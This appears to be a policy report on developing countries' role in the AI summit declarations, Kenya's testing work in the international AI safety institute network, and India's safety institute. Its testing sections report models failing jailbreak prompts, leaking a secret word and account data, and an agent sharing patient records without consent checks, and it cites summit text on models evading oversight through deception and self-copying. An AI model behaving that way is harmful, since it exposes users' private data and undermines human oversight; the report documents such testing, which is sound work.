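# Developing countries in the AI safety summits and the dispute over frontier-risk priorities

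## Which developing countries signed the summit declarations

The AI summits bring together governments, companies and researchers. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea and Britain led the second in Seoul in May 2024. France and India co-chaired the third in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. Each summit produced at least one declaration for governments to endorse. Seven developing countries signed the first declaration, and about forty signed the latest. Over the same period, the focus of the declarations moved away from the dangers of AI and towards access and economic growth.

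Britain called the first meeting to identify next steps for "the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Frontier risk is the severe harm that these models' capabilities could cause, such as helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, deceiving people, or escaping human control. Deployment risk depends instead on where a system operates and who runs it. For example, a mediocre credit-scoring model can harm poor borrowers by shutting them out of loans, even though it is far from the frontier.

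In the week before the Bletchley summit, Britain also announced an AI Safety Institute, which the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) described as the world's first. An AI safety institute is a government body, or an office with a government mandate, that tests AI models and studies their risks.

None of the declarations is binding. Governments "affirm", "recognise" and "resolve", and no clause carries a penalty. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that EU member states approved the Paris statement as a non-binding instrument ("NBI"), and *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, a news account, describes the New Delhi declaration as non-binding.

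### Whom to count

"Developing country" and the looser "Global South" have no agreed definitions. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, prefer "Global Majority", meaning countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and whose communities others have racialised as minorities. Because that definition is hard to use for counting, this section uses a cruder rule. It counts a country as developing if it lies in one of those regions and is not Australia, Cyprus, Israel, Japan, New Zealand or South Korea, and it treats Russia as European.

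Seven countries pass this test but are borderline cases. China builds frontier models. Chile, Singapore and the Gulf states (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Oman) are rich, and Türkiye lies in both Europe and Asia. These seven have their own rows in the table below because including them changes the totals and, in one case, the trend. A stricter income test would also remove some smaller states, such as Uruguay and Seychelles.

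### The lists

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists twenty-eight countries and the EU. Seven are developing countries (Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda), and six more are borderline. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) points out that the host has usually decided who takes part, so a government's absence from the list is weak evidence of its views.

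Seoul needs more care because it produced two texts with different signatories. Leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the first, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The ten were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, so no developing country took part unless Singapore counts as one. The same group put its name to an annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which set out the ambition of an international network on the science of AI safety. (Kenya, which had no part in the annex, entered that network afterwards.)

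A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). This is the Seoul text that developing countries signed. Six of the Bletchley seven signed it, as did Mexico, but Brazil and China did not. Accounts of Seoul often obscure these differences. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* gives the same 28 participants for both summits, but the ministerial list lacks three of the Bletchley countries and includes two new ones. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, correctly reports that China did not sign the Seoul Declaration, but that was the leaders' text, which India and Kenya did not sign either.

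Several lists of the Paris signatories circulate. The table follows the list the French presidency's press service issued on 11 February 2025 with the AI Action Summit's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025). That list has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, and the same 60 names appear in the English version of the AI Action Summit (2025) statement on the Canadian prime minister's website. Another copy, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has a rougher list of 73 entries, which repeats Estonia, omits Cambodia and includes bodies such as UNESCO and the AI company Hugging Face.

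Sources also differ on how many signed the Paris declaration. AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) reports 61 countries, citing the Élysée, while the French foreign ministry's *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a May memo, lists 64 countries and international organisations. The Paris column may therefore be missing a few late signatories.

The two most conspicuous countries that did not sign the Paris statement, the United States and Britain, were rich ones. Reuters reported that the United States gave no immediate reason, and a spokesperson for the British prime minister said Britain would sign only what was in its "national interest". The British government also complained that the statement had too little practical content on global governance, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. *Multilateralism in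 the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes both refusals to the words "inclusive and sustainable", which may be right about the United States but is not the reason Britain gave.

Both governments signed in New Delhi. The number of endorsements kept rising after the summit closed, and the totals include organisations as well as countries. On 21 February 2026 India announced 88 endorsements. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said these came from 86 countries and two international organisations, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) gives the total as "88 countries", which is two too many by Vaishnaw's count.

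Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91, as IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported on 24 February. With the addition of Colombia, the list that India's foreign ministry publishes with the AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration now has 92 names. They are 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The list includes Kenya and Brazil but not Nigeria or South Africa.

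| | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul ministerial 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brazil | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Nigeria | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Philippines | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Mexico | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Armenia, Cambodia, Kazakhstan, Morocco, Senegal | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Djibouti, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay | – | – | Yes | – |
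| Bangladesh, Bhutan, Bolivia, Botswana, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Egypt, Ethiopia, Fiji, Gambia, Guatemala, Guyana, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Maldives, Mauritius, Mozambique, Myanmar, Nepal, Paraguay, Peru, Seychelles, Sri Lanka, Suriname, Tajikistan, Tanzania, Trinidad and Tobago, Uzbekistan | – | – | – | Yes |
| *Borderline:* Chile, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Borderline:* China | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
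| *Borderline:* Saudi Arabia | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| *Borderline:* Türkiye | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| *Borderline:* Oman | – | – | – | Yes |
| **Developing countries** | 7 of 28 | 7 of 27 | 16 of 58 | 41 of 90 |
| **With borderline cases** | 13 of 28 | 12 of 27 | 20 of 58 | 47 of 90 |

India, Indonesia, Kenya and Rwanda were the only developing countries to sign at every summit. Chile, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates also signed at every summit. Brazil and the Philippines each missed one text but signed a later one.

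Nigeria is the most striking absence from the New Delhi declaration. It signed the first three texts, and in Paris it was one of nine founding members of a platform for public-interest AI, along with Kenya, Morocco, India, Chile and four European countries. The New Delhi list also omits South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and Djibouti, which had signed for the first time in Paris, and the African Union Commission, which had signed there too. A missing name could reflect a refusal, the lack of an invitation or unfinished paperwork, so no single absence is strong evidence of policy.

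The number of developing countries that signed more than doubled in Paris, but their share of signatories rose only from about 26% to 28% (bottom rows of the table). With the borderline cases included, their share fell from 44% to 34%. Most of the new signatories in Paris were European. Developing countries approached half of the signatories only in New Delhi.

### How the wording moved

The declaration that the UK government published on the first day at Bletchley refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and singles out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. It also has a paragraph on risks in daily life, including bias and privacy, that covers housing, employment, health and justice. It mentions developing countries once, in a sentence that welcomes policies to help them build AI capacity and close the "development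 gap".

The ministers' statement from the AI Seoul Summit is the most specific of the four on severe risk. It describes models that could meaningfully help non-state actors develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. It also describes models that could evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by copying and adapting themselves without permission. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

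The same statement also has a section on inclusivity, in which the ministers call for joint research and talent development with developing countries and encourage those countries to take part in international discussions. In the safety section, the ministers recognise that testing methods need to account for cultural and linguistic diversity. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda signed the statement. Whatever their governments thought of the balance, the strong language on frontier risk did not stop them from signing, although the text is non-binding and signing it committed them to little.

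The AI Action Summit statement from Paris does not mention the thresholds, weapons or loss of control, and does not use the word "catastrophic". In one short paragraph on "Trust and Safety", the signatories commend the earlier summits, note the voluntary commitments made there, and promise further work on information integrity and transparency. Development is much more prominent. The first priority is making AI accessible in order to reduce digital divides, and the signatories stress "the need and urgency" of narrowing inequalities and helping developing countries to build capacity. They also acknowledge the African Union's AI strategy, among other initiatives, and make separate commitments on energy use and jobs.

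The declaration from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi drops the words "risk", "safety", "harm" and "frontier" entirely. The closest equivalent is a section on "Secure and Trusted AI", in which the signatories note that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important and recognise industry-led voluntary measures. The rest covers affordable access to AI resources, economic growth, science, skills and energy efficiency.

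The New Delhi declaration also omits the phrase "developing countries", which the Bletchley and Paris texts each use once and the Seoul statement uses twice. Its signatories write of "enabling all countries" to develop and deploy AI, and they mostly "take note" of voluntary charters, platforms and playbooks. The declaration has the most signatories from developing countries and is almost entirely about development, but it contains no promise addressed to those countries in particular.

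Changes in membership do not explain the changes in wording very well. The wording changed most sharply in Paris, where developing countries made up about the same share of signatories as before and the host was a rich European state. The French foreign ministry says in its memo that France sought to widen the discussion beyond risks. India shared the chair, so a developing country had a part in the change, but there is no sign that a growing bloc of signatories pushed a reluctant host. Membership is a stronger explanation for New Delhi, where the host and nearly half the signatories were developing countries.

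The New Delhi declaration also had to suit the United States and the United Kingdom, neither of which had signed the previous one. According to the Deccan Chronicle, the American delegation still warned against centralised global control of AI. A declaration of voluntary initiatives was probably easier for the United States to sign.

### What a signature measures

A government's signature on a declaration does not show who wrote the text or who else attended the summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the confirmed attendees at Bletchley. Besides governments and multilateral bodies, it includes 86 organisations, of which 46 were from academia and civil society and the other 40 were mostly companies. Three of the 86 came from developing countries: the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, and Rise Networks, a Nigerian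 company.

Another six organisations on the list are from China, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, the Philippines and Rwanda signed the declaration, but no company, university or advocacy group from these countries is on the list. Argentina did not sign, although one of its universities is on the list.

On the summit's second day, leaders of ten countries and the EU held a smaller meeting with the heads of AI companies to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the governments represented, and the same group issued the Seoul Declaration six months later. So at both of the first two summits, the developing countries signed the broad ministerial text, while a smaller group dealt with the testing of models and, at Seoul, with cooperation between safety institutes.

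Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (2026) reports that attendance grew from about 100 participants at Bletchley to more than 1,000 in Paris and 600,000 in New Delhi. The Bletchley and New Delhi figures are not comparable, since Bletchley was a closed meeting and New Delhi drew crowds. Even a large country can sign a declaration without taking much part in the summit. China endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but one participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* found Chinese participation "almost nonexistent", because the dates overlapped with Chinese New Year.

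EU member states finished voting on the Paris statement on 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union. Okolo and Raji do not discuss this vote, but they argue that inclusion should mean a significant role in originating agreements, and that an invitation to sign a text others have already drafted is not enough. They see a "glaring absence of Global Majority leadership" in the summits that Britain, South Korea and France led, and they treat India's turn as host as a positive signal.

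Okolo and Raji's own counts cover other agreements. As of July 2025, none of the 16 signatories of the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, was a Global Majority country, though five such countries had helped negotiate it: Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay. The AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, have more Global Majority support. Four OECD members from the Global Majority (Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico) back them, and Okolo and Raji name five non-members that adhere to them: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay.

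A much bleaker and more widely repeated figure is that 118 of the UN's 193 member states have taken part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives, and only seven have taken part in all of them. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites this figure from a UN report as evidence of a lack of representation. A chart in a conference report by CAS Strategies (2024) lists the seven initiatives, which include the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial text.

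Another is a statement by ministers of the G7, the group of seven rich democracies, so at most seven countries could have joined all seven initiatives. The figure of 118 UN members that joined none is more reliable, but the sample stops in 2024. By the lists above, 97 members have now signed at least one summit text, and roughly half have signed none. The earlier count found only 75 members in any of the seven initiatives, even though it included five agreements besides the summits.

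Many of the remaining non-signatories are African, as only twelve African countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration. *India AI Impact Summit*, Nalwoga's assessment for the African digital-policy group CIPESA, describes a "stark representation gap" at the summit, although Africans had taken part in the preparatory working groups. Lack of interest in AI declarations is very unlikely to be the explanation, because 49 of the African Union's 55 members, by Okolo and Raji's count, had endorsed an Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence ten months earlier, at a summit in Kigali that Rwanda organised with the World Economic Forum.

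## Kenya's place in the international network of AI safety institutes

Kenya's government is the only one in Africa that tests AI models jointly with the governments of richer countries. It does this through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network), which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Kenyan testers have since checked how several models behave in Kiswahili and written their own test tasks. They published this work under the name "Kenya AISI", although in July 2026 the Kenyan government was still only proposing to create an AI safety institute.

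The Network grew out of the Seoul Statement of Intent, which Germany and Italy, unlike Kenya, had joined. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, described both countries as likely future members. In September 2024, however, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and secretary of state, Antony Blinken, announced that Kenya would take the last founding place. The other members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Germany and Italy kept an indirect voice through the EU. Kenya was the only member that was not rich, which probably counted in its favour.

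Kenya could join the International Network of AI Safety Institutes without having a safety institute because the network's *Mission Statement* (2024), dated 21 November, describes the members as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices". France and Australia also benefited from this wording, since CSIS expected their institutes to come later too. The members set four priorities: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. Under inclusion, they planned to share information and technical tools with countries "at all levels of development".

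The office of Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy on technology, took Kenya's seat. Opoku writes in *What Kenya gets right on AI governance* that President William Ruto appointed Thigo in March 2024 and that the envoy's office sits within the presidency and the foreign affairs department. Thigo already belonged to the UN secretary-general's 39-member advisory body on AI. Mabonga reported for the state news agency, in *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*, that Thigo represented Kenya in San Francisco.

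Thigo is a diplomat with a very wide brief, and testing AI models is at most a small part of it. *Newsletter January 2026* (2026), from the Office of the Special Envoy on Technology, covers satellite data for climate policy, a speech to military leaders, talks with Uber about green transport and a food trade fair.

### The multilingual test

Every member except the United States took part in the Network's second joint testing exercise, which ran until about February 2025. A joint testing exercise is a trial in which members test the same AI models with a shared method. This one examined whether models' safeguards hold up in languages other than English. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, describe the procedure:

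1. The testers took 699 English prompts from three existing datasets. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its instructions.
2. They translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, although some languages received only part of the set. They combined human and machine translation, and native speakers checked the results. This produced over 6,000 new prompts.
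3. Singapore's institute ran the prompts, in all ten languages including English, on Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download.
4. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. An acceptable answer had to be relevant and avoid enabling harm.
5. Each country's team then judged the answers in its own languages. Where people and the judging model disagreed, the human verdict counted.

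On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. Scores in most languages were slightly lower than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15 points of the English score. Jailbreaking was the weakest category. In a typical jailbreaking prompt, a bank's chatbot has instructions to discuss only the logged-in customer's account, and the customer asks for somebody else's balance.

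In Kiswahili, only about 50% of answers to jailbreaking prompts were acceptable for at least one of the models. Rates were about as low in Japanese and Korean, so a shortage of Kiswahili training text can't be the whole explanation. Kiswahili stood out for the gap between the two models, which reached 31 percentage points in one category. A Kenyan bank or clinic's choice of model could therefore make its service much safer or much less safe. However, Vij and colleagues kept the scores anonymous, so neither could learn from the report which model to avoid.

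The Kenyan team's chapter has no figures of its own, but its examples show how the models failed. One model said it would not reveal a secret word but revealed it in the same answer. Models answered some Kiswahili prompts entirely in English. They responded to others by repeating the prompt, or by giving part of a harmful procedure and then warning that it was illegal. When asked what to do after someone hacks an online tax account, a model explained how to view the account's transactions.

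The judging model made mistakes too. One answer began "Samahani, siwezi..." ("Sorry, I can't..."), a clear refusal, but the judging model didn't record it as one. It usually made the opposite mistake, counting more refusals than the Kenyan annotators did. Overall, it disagreed with people on no more than 5% of Kiswahili answers, compared with 18.9% of Japanese ones.

These results are rough. The testers scored each language from a single run, and most languages had only a few annotators. Translated prompts sometimes kept English names or references to Japanese celebrities, so they were unlike what a Kenyan user would type. For the jailbreaking prompts, the testers also merged the chatbot's instructions and the user's message into one text, which made it harder for a model to distinguish them. Newer models have long since replaced both Mistral Large and Gemma 2, so the percentages are a poor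 guide to the models Kenyans use in late 2026. The lessons about method remain more useful, especially the advice to rewrite prompts for each culture.

### The test of AI agents

The third exercise tested AI agents, models that plan a task and carry it out with tools such as email or a browser. In one strand, led by Singapore, the testers gave two agents 156 tasks per language involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the testers adapted most of the tasks from public datasets. Only Kenya wrote tasks from scratch. It contributed ten on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools that the agents needed.

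The Kenyan team also translated tasks and tools into Kiswahili and annotated the results. In a separate cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU ran the tests, and Kenya was one of five participants that analysed the transcripts, according to UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*.

The agents behaved safely in about a third of the Kiswahili tasks. One did so in about half and the other in a fifth, both close to their averages across all languages. They did only slightly better in English overall, so the main problem was the agents, not Kiswahili. In one case, the stronger agent shared patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had consented.

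The pass rates exaggerate the danger because some failures were harmless, such as when a broken tool kept an agent from completing an innocent task. As in the previous exercise, the scores come from single runs.

The judging models did much worse this time, disagreeing with the Kenyan annotators on about 40% of Kiswahili tasks, one of the highest rates for any language. An institute without Kiswahili speakers could have run the same tests and got a badly distorted result, which is the best argument for having Kenya's testers in the Network.

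### What stands behind "Kenya AISI"

Both reports credit their Kiswahili chapters to "Kenya AISI". No founding law, staff list or budget for a body of that name appears to be public. The contributor lists do not give countries, but in both reports Angela Kinuthia, Jean Wangari, Michael Michie and Stephanie Kasaon are listed between the Japanese and Korean teams, so they are very probably the Kenyan team.

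Kasaon and Michie also contributed to *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026), which lists Kasaon's affiliations as DAIvolve Technologies and the Action Lab, and Michie's as Everse Technology. So at least two of the testers seem to have had jobs outside any safety institute.

The Action Lab originated in a technology partnership that Britain chose Kenya to pilot in 2024. The partnership was to produce a road map for a "Kenya Emerging Tech Institute and Action Lab", according to ACTS's *Kenya-UK partnership on emerging technologies*. By January 2026 the lab was operating, and it met with the Emerging Technologies Institute to choose 17 priority AI projects from a list of 40, according to the envoy's newsletter. The projects ranged from conservation and public services to "trust and safety". "Kenya AISI" was most likely a small team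 assembled around the envoy's office and this lab, which would fit the Network's category of a government-mandated office better than that of an institute.

The government's plans support this reading. In July 2026 the ICT ministry published a draft policy on AI and other emerging technologies that would create a Kenya AI Safety Institute, according to the Nairobi newspaper The Star (2026). The institute would check high-risk systems for bias, security and compliance with ethical standards before they are widely used. Techpoint Africa, a news site, describes it as an independent technical centre that would also track incidents and red-team models, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave. Public consultation on the draft ran from 21 July to 4 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Kenya*.

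If the government creates the institute, it will operate alongside a national AI strategy and possibly a new AI commissioner. Kenya launched the strategy, which covers 2025–2030, in March 2025. It is built around infrastructure, data and research, with governance as a supporting element. The AI Bill of 2026 would establish an independent commissioner to classify AI systems by risk and audit them, according to EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). Parliament had not passed the bill when EY wrote in June. EY's summary does not mention a safety institute, and it is unclear how the commissioner's audits would fit with the institute's tests.

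On 30 June 2026 the Cabinet also set up a standing committee on AI to steer the strategy and coordinate ministries. In *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, welcomes the committee, partly because the strategy had identified fragmentation as a weakness. It also warns that the bill and the policies may not match because Kenya is drafting them in parallel.

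Kenya also splits its domestic and international work on AI between different parts of government. The ICT ministry runs the strategy and drafted the policy, while the envoy has represented Kenya in the Network. A functioning institute could bring the two together, but only if the government funds and staffs it.

### The Network after its renaming

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped the word "safety" from the Network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became coordinator. The United States had been the first chair. The British government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents the change as a closer focus on the science of testing. It describes the members as "representing major global economies" and does not mention inclusion,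 one of the Network's four original priorities.

When the Network met again in Seoul in July 2026, it still had its ten founding members, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Kenya was still the only African member, and India was not a member. The members had just completed their first best-practice guide, for independent evaluators of AI models. The institutes of Singapore, Canada and France published companion papers on open questions in testing, but Kenya did not.

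Kenya has also worked with other members outside the Network. In September 2026 Thigo said Kenya was preparing a declaration on AI safety with several countries, including Australia and Britain, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026). Kenya's efforts focus particularly on protecting children.

Opoku, who founded an index of AI governance in Africa, treats Kenya's seat in the network as proof that the country has reached the "top table" and as a model for other African governments. Orembo, writing for Tech Policy Press in July 2026, calls Kenya's participation an encouraging first step, but says the country still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems, contribute benchmarks and test independently.

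The record of the two exercises mostly supports Orembo. Kenya has made a start on benchmarks, with ten tasks, but it has not yet shown that it can test independently, because Singapore ran the Kiswahili tests both times. Japan and Australia ran their own tests in the second exercise, as did France and South Korea in the third. Kenya has also had no visible part in setting the agenda, since other members led both exercises.

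Even so, Kenya's seat is more than symbolic. The organisers chose languages partly according to which ones the members' experts spoke. Kiswahili was the only African language in either exercise, and without Kenya there would very likely have been none. The Kenyan annotators also caught errors that the judging models missed, and no other member is known to have had the speakers to do that. But nobody in these exercises tested Hausa, Amharic or Yoruba, and nobody will until the Network admits a country whose testers speak them or pays for outside help.

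## India's AI Safety Institute and the New Delhi summit

India has announced a safety institute but does not appear to have tested a frontier model, whereas Kenya has tested AI models without having an institute. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025. By October 2026 the government was funding thirteen research projects in the institute's field, but an official still said the institute had yet to be formally created. India achieved more as a summit host. In New Delhi in February 2026 it got leading AI companies to make two voluntary promises, one on usage data and one on testing in more languages. Participants discussed severe risks at the summit, but these barely appeared in its official results.

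### A small centre with many partners

By December 2024 the government had consulted companies, academics, civil society groups and international bodies about the institute's scope and operating model, according to *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), a written answer in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament. Derek O'Brien, an opposition member, had asked whether the institute would advise or regulate, and how the government would select its members. Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, replied at length about India's AI programme but answered neither question.

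That programme is the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year scheme that pays for computing power, datasets, training and start-ups. The institute belongs to its "Safe and Trusted AI" pillar. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a hub-and-spoke design, in which universities and companies join a central hub and carry out the projects. In May 2025 IndiaAI invited organisations to apply as partners. Under the call, each partner would set up its own "cell" and take on work that the institute assigned. No list of the chosen partners appears to be public.

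Prasada's answer had already listed eight of the thirteen projects, so those eight are older than the institute. Several deal with bias. The National Institute of Technology Raipur is working on bias in health care systems, IIT Roorkee on synthetic data to make datasets less skewed, and IIIT Delhi on tools to assess models' fairness. Civic Data Labs is building ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for auditing algorithms with public participation. Other teams work on privacy, on explaining the decisions of security systems, and on machine unlearning, which removes particular information from a trained model.

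In a second round, a committee picked five projects from more than 400 proposals, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office. They include two deepfake detectors, one by IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras, and work on bias audits and resilience testing. The start may have been slow, since five months later a government magazine, New India Samachar (2026), listed only eight projects as under way.

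Most of this work addresses deployment risk. Machine unlearning could also help with frontier risk, for example by removing knowledge of pathogens from a model, but none of the project titles mentions weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. India's institute has so far funded research teams to build tools that others might use in testing. Britain's institute has its own technical staff and has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release, looking for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

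The budgets differ just as much. India's government allotted ₹20.46 crore (about $2.4 million) over five years to the Safe and Trusted AI pillar, according to another parliamentary answer (Rajya Sabha, 2024). That is 0.2% of the mission's ₹10,372 crore, while computing capacity gets 44%. Britain put £100 million into the task force that became its institute, roughly fifty times the budget of India's whole pillar. The Indian figure predates the institute's announcement, so the government may have raised it since.

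The mission as a whole has also spent less than planned. The government cut the mission's 2025–26 budget from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore and set aside ₹1,000 crore for the following year, according to *India AI Mission* (2026) by the Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre in Bengaluru. Takshashila finds that much of the money so far has gone to computing subsidies and that most other pillars seem to get little attention.

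### Whether the institute exists

Sources disagree on whether the institute has been established. IndiaAI's 2025 call for partners said it already existed, as did Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) that September. Two weeks later Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI mission's chief operating officer, said the mission would add projects after the institute's "formal constitution", according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). An opinion piece published the same month was titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026, Hindustan Times).

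These accounts are compatible if the institute is a funding programme with a name and a mandate but no separate organisation. That is probably the case, since no director, staff list or test report appears to be public.

India's national AI governance guidelines, which the IT ministry released in November 2025, give the institute a larger role. They recommend that it do research, develop draft standards and testing methods, work with international bodies and advise regulators, and that the government give it adequate resources. They give it no power to demand a test or delay a release. According to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), they also advise regulators to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless necessary, and one of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint".

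The guidelines do include a frontier risk, loss of control, and recommend mandatory human oversight in sensitive and critical sectors to guard against it. This measure would apply to organisations using an AI system and would not show what a new model can do before its release.

The guidelines also recommended two other bodies, and the ministry has set up both. In April 2026 it formed an inter-ministerial group to coordinate AI policy, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology established AI Governance and Economic Group* (2026). An expert committee now advises the ministry alongside the group, and IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* lists Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras among its members. Since the government could evidently create new bodies quickly, the institute's delay looks like a matter of priority.

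There is no sign that India gets access to frontier models before their release. The closest thing is a negotiation, reported in IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). In July 2026 India was in talks with the United States about joining Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets selected organisations use a powerful, restricted model to look for security flaws. India wanted to check its critical digital infrastructure, which would protect Indian systems but would not evaluate the model's own dangers.

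India has also stayed outside the Network, even though the members planned to continue their discussions at the New Delhi summit, according to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), a notice from NIST, the American standards agency.

It is unclear whether India applied to join or turned down an invitation. The missing formalities can't fully explain India's absence, because Kenya joined without an institute. India has more AI researchers than Kenya and could contribute testers in many more languages. The second joint exercise included Telugu, although India did not take part, but it did not include Hindi or Bengali.

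Indian experts with different views on regulation agree that the country needs to test more. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the testing company AiEnsured told Business Standard that he wants a regulator that can delay the release of an unsafe frontier model. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X, prefers voluntary rules for models and binding ones for uses such as hiring and credit, at least until an Indian lab trains at frontier scale. But he too put independent testing ahead of another set of principles. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, which has a part in two of the thirteen projects, complained that India "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date".

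### How India used its turn as host

The New Delhi summit was the first of the series in the Global South. India organised it around seven themes, which it called "chakras": skills, social inclusion, safe and trusted AI, science, resilience and efficiency, access to AI resources, and economic development. Safety was therefore only one of the themes, whereas it had been the subject of the whole Bletchley summit. According to the Press Information Bureau, more than 100 countries took part in the working groups on the seven themes.

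The summit's results followed its themes. The Asia Group's *The big picture India's AI trajectory from consensus to capability* lists a network of AI-for-science institutions, a platform for sharing social projects, a playbook on workforce development and principles for energy-efficient infrastructure. The result most relevant to safety was the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that countries can adapt. It could help a government without testers get started, but someone still has to build and update the tools.

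India also pursued its own commercial and strategic interests. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported for Fortune that Vaishnaw said he expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains, on the sidelines of the summit. Some policymakers told Nolan that the event often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting.

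### The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments

On 19 February Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which contain two promises:

- **Usage data.** Companies will publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity.
- **Multilingual evaluation.** Companies will strengthen the testing of their systems in under-represented languages and cultural settings, especially in the Global South.

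The published lists of signatories differ. The Asia Group names eleven: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere, and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* leaves out Amazon and Cohere. Neither list includes a Chinese company. All four Indian developers receive computing subsidies from the IndiaAI Mission, according to Takshashila, so the ministry has some leverage over them, but much less over the American companies, whose models matter more.

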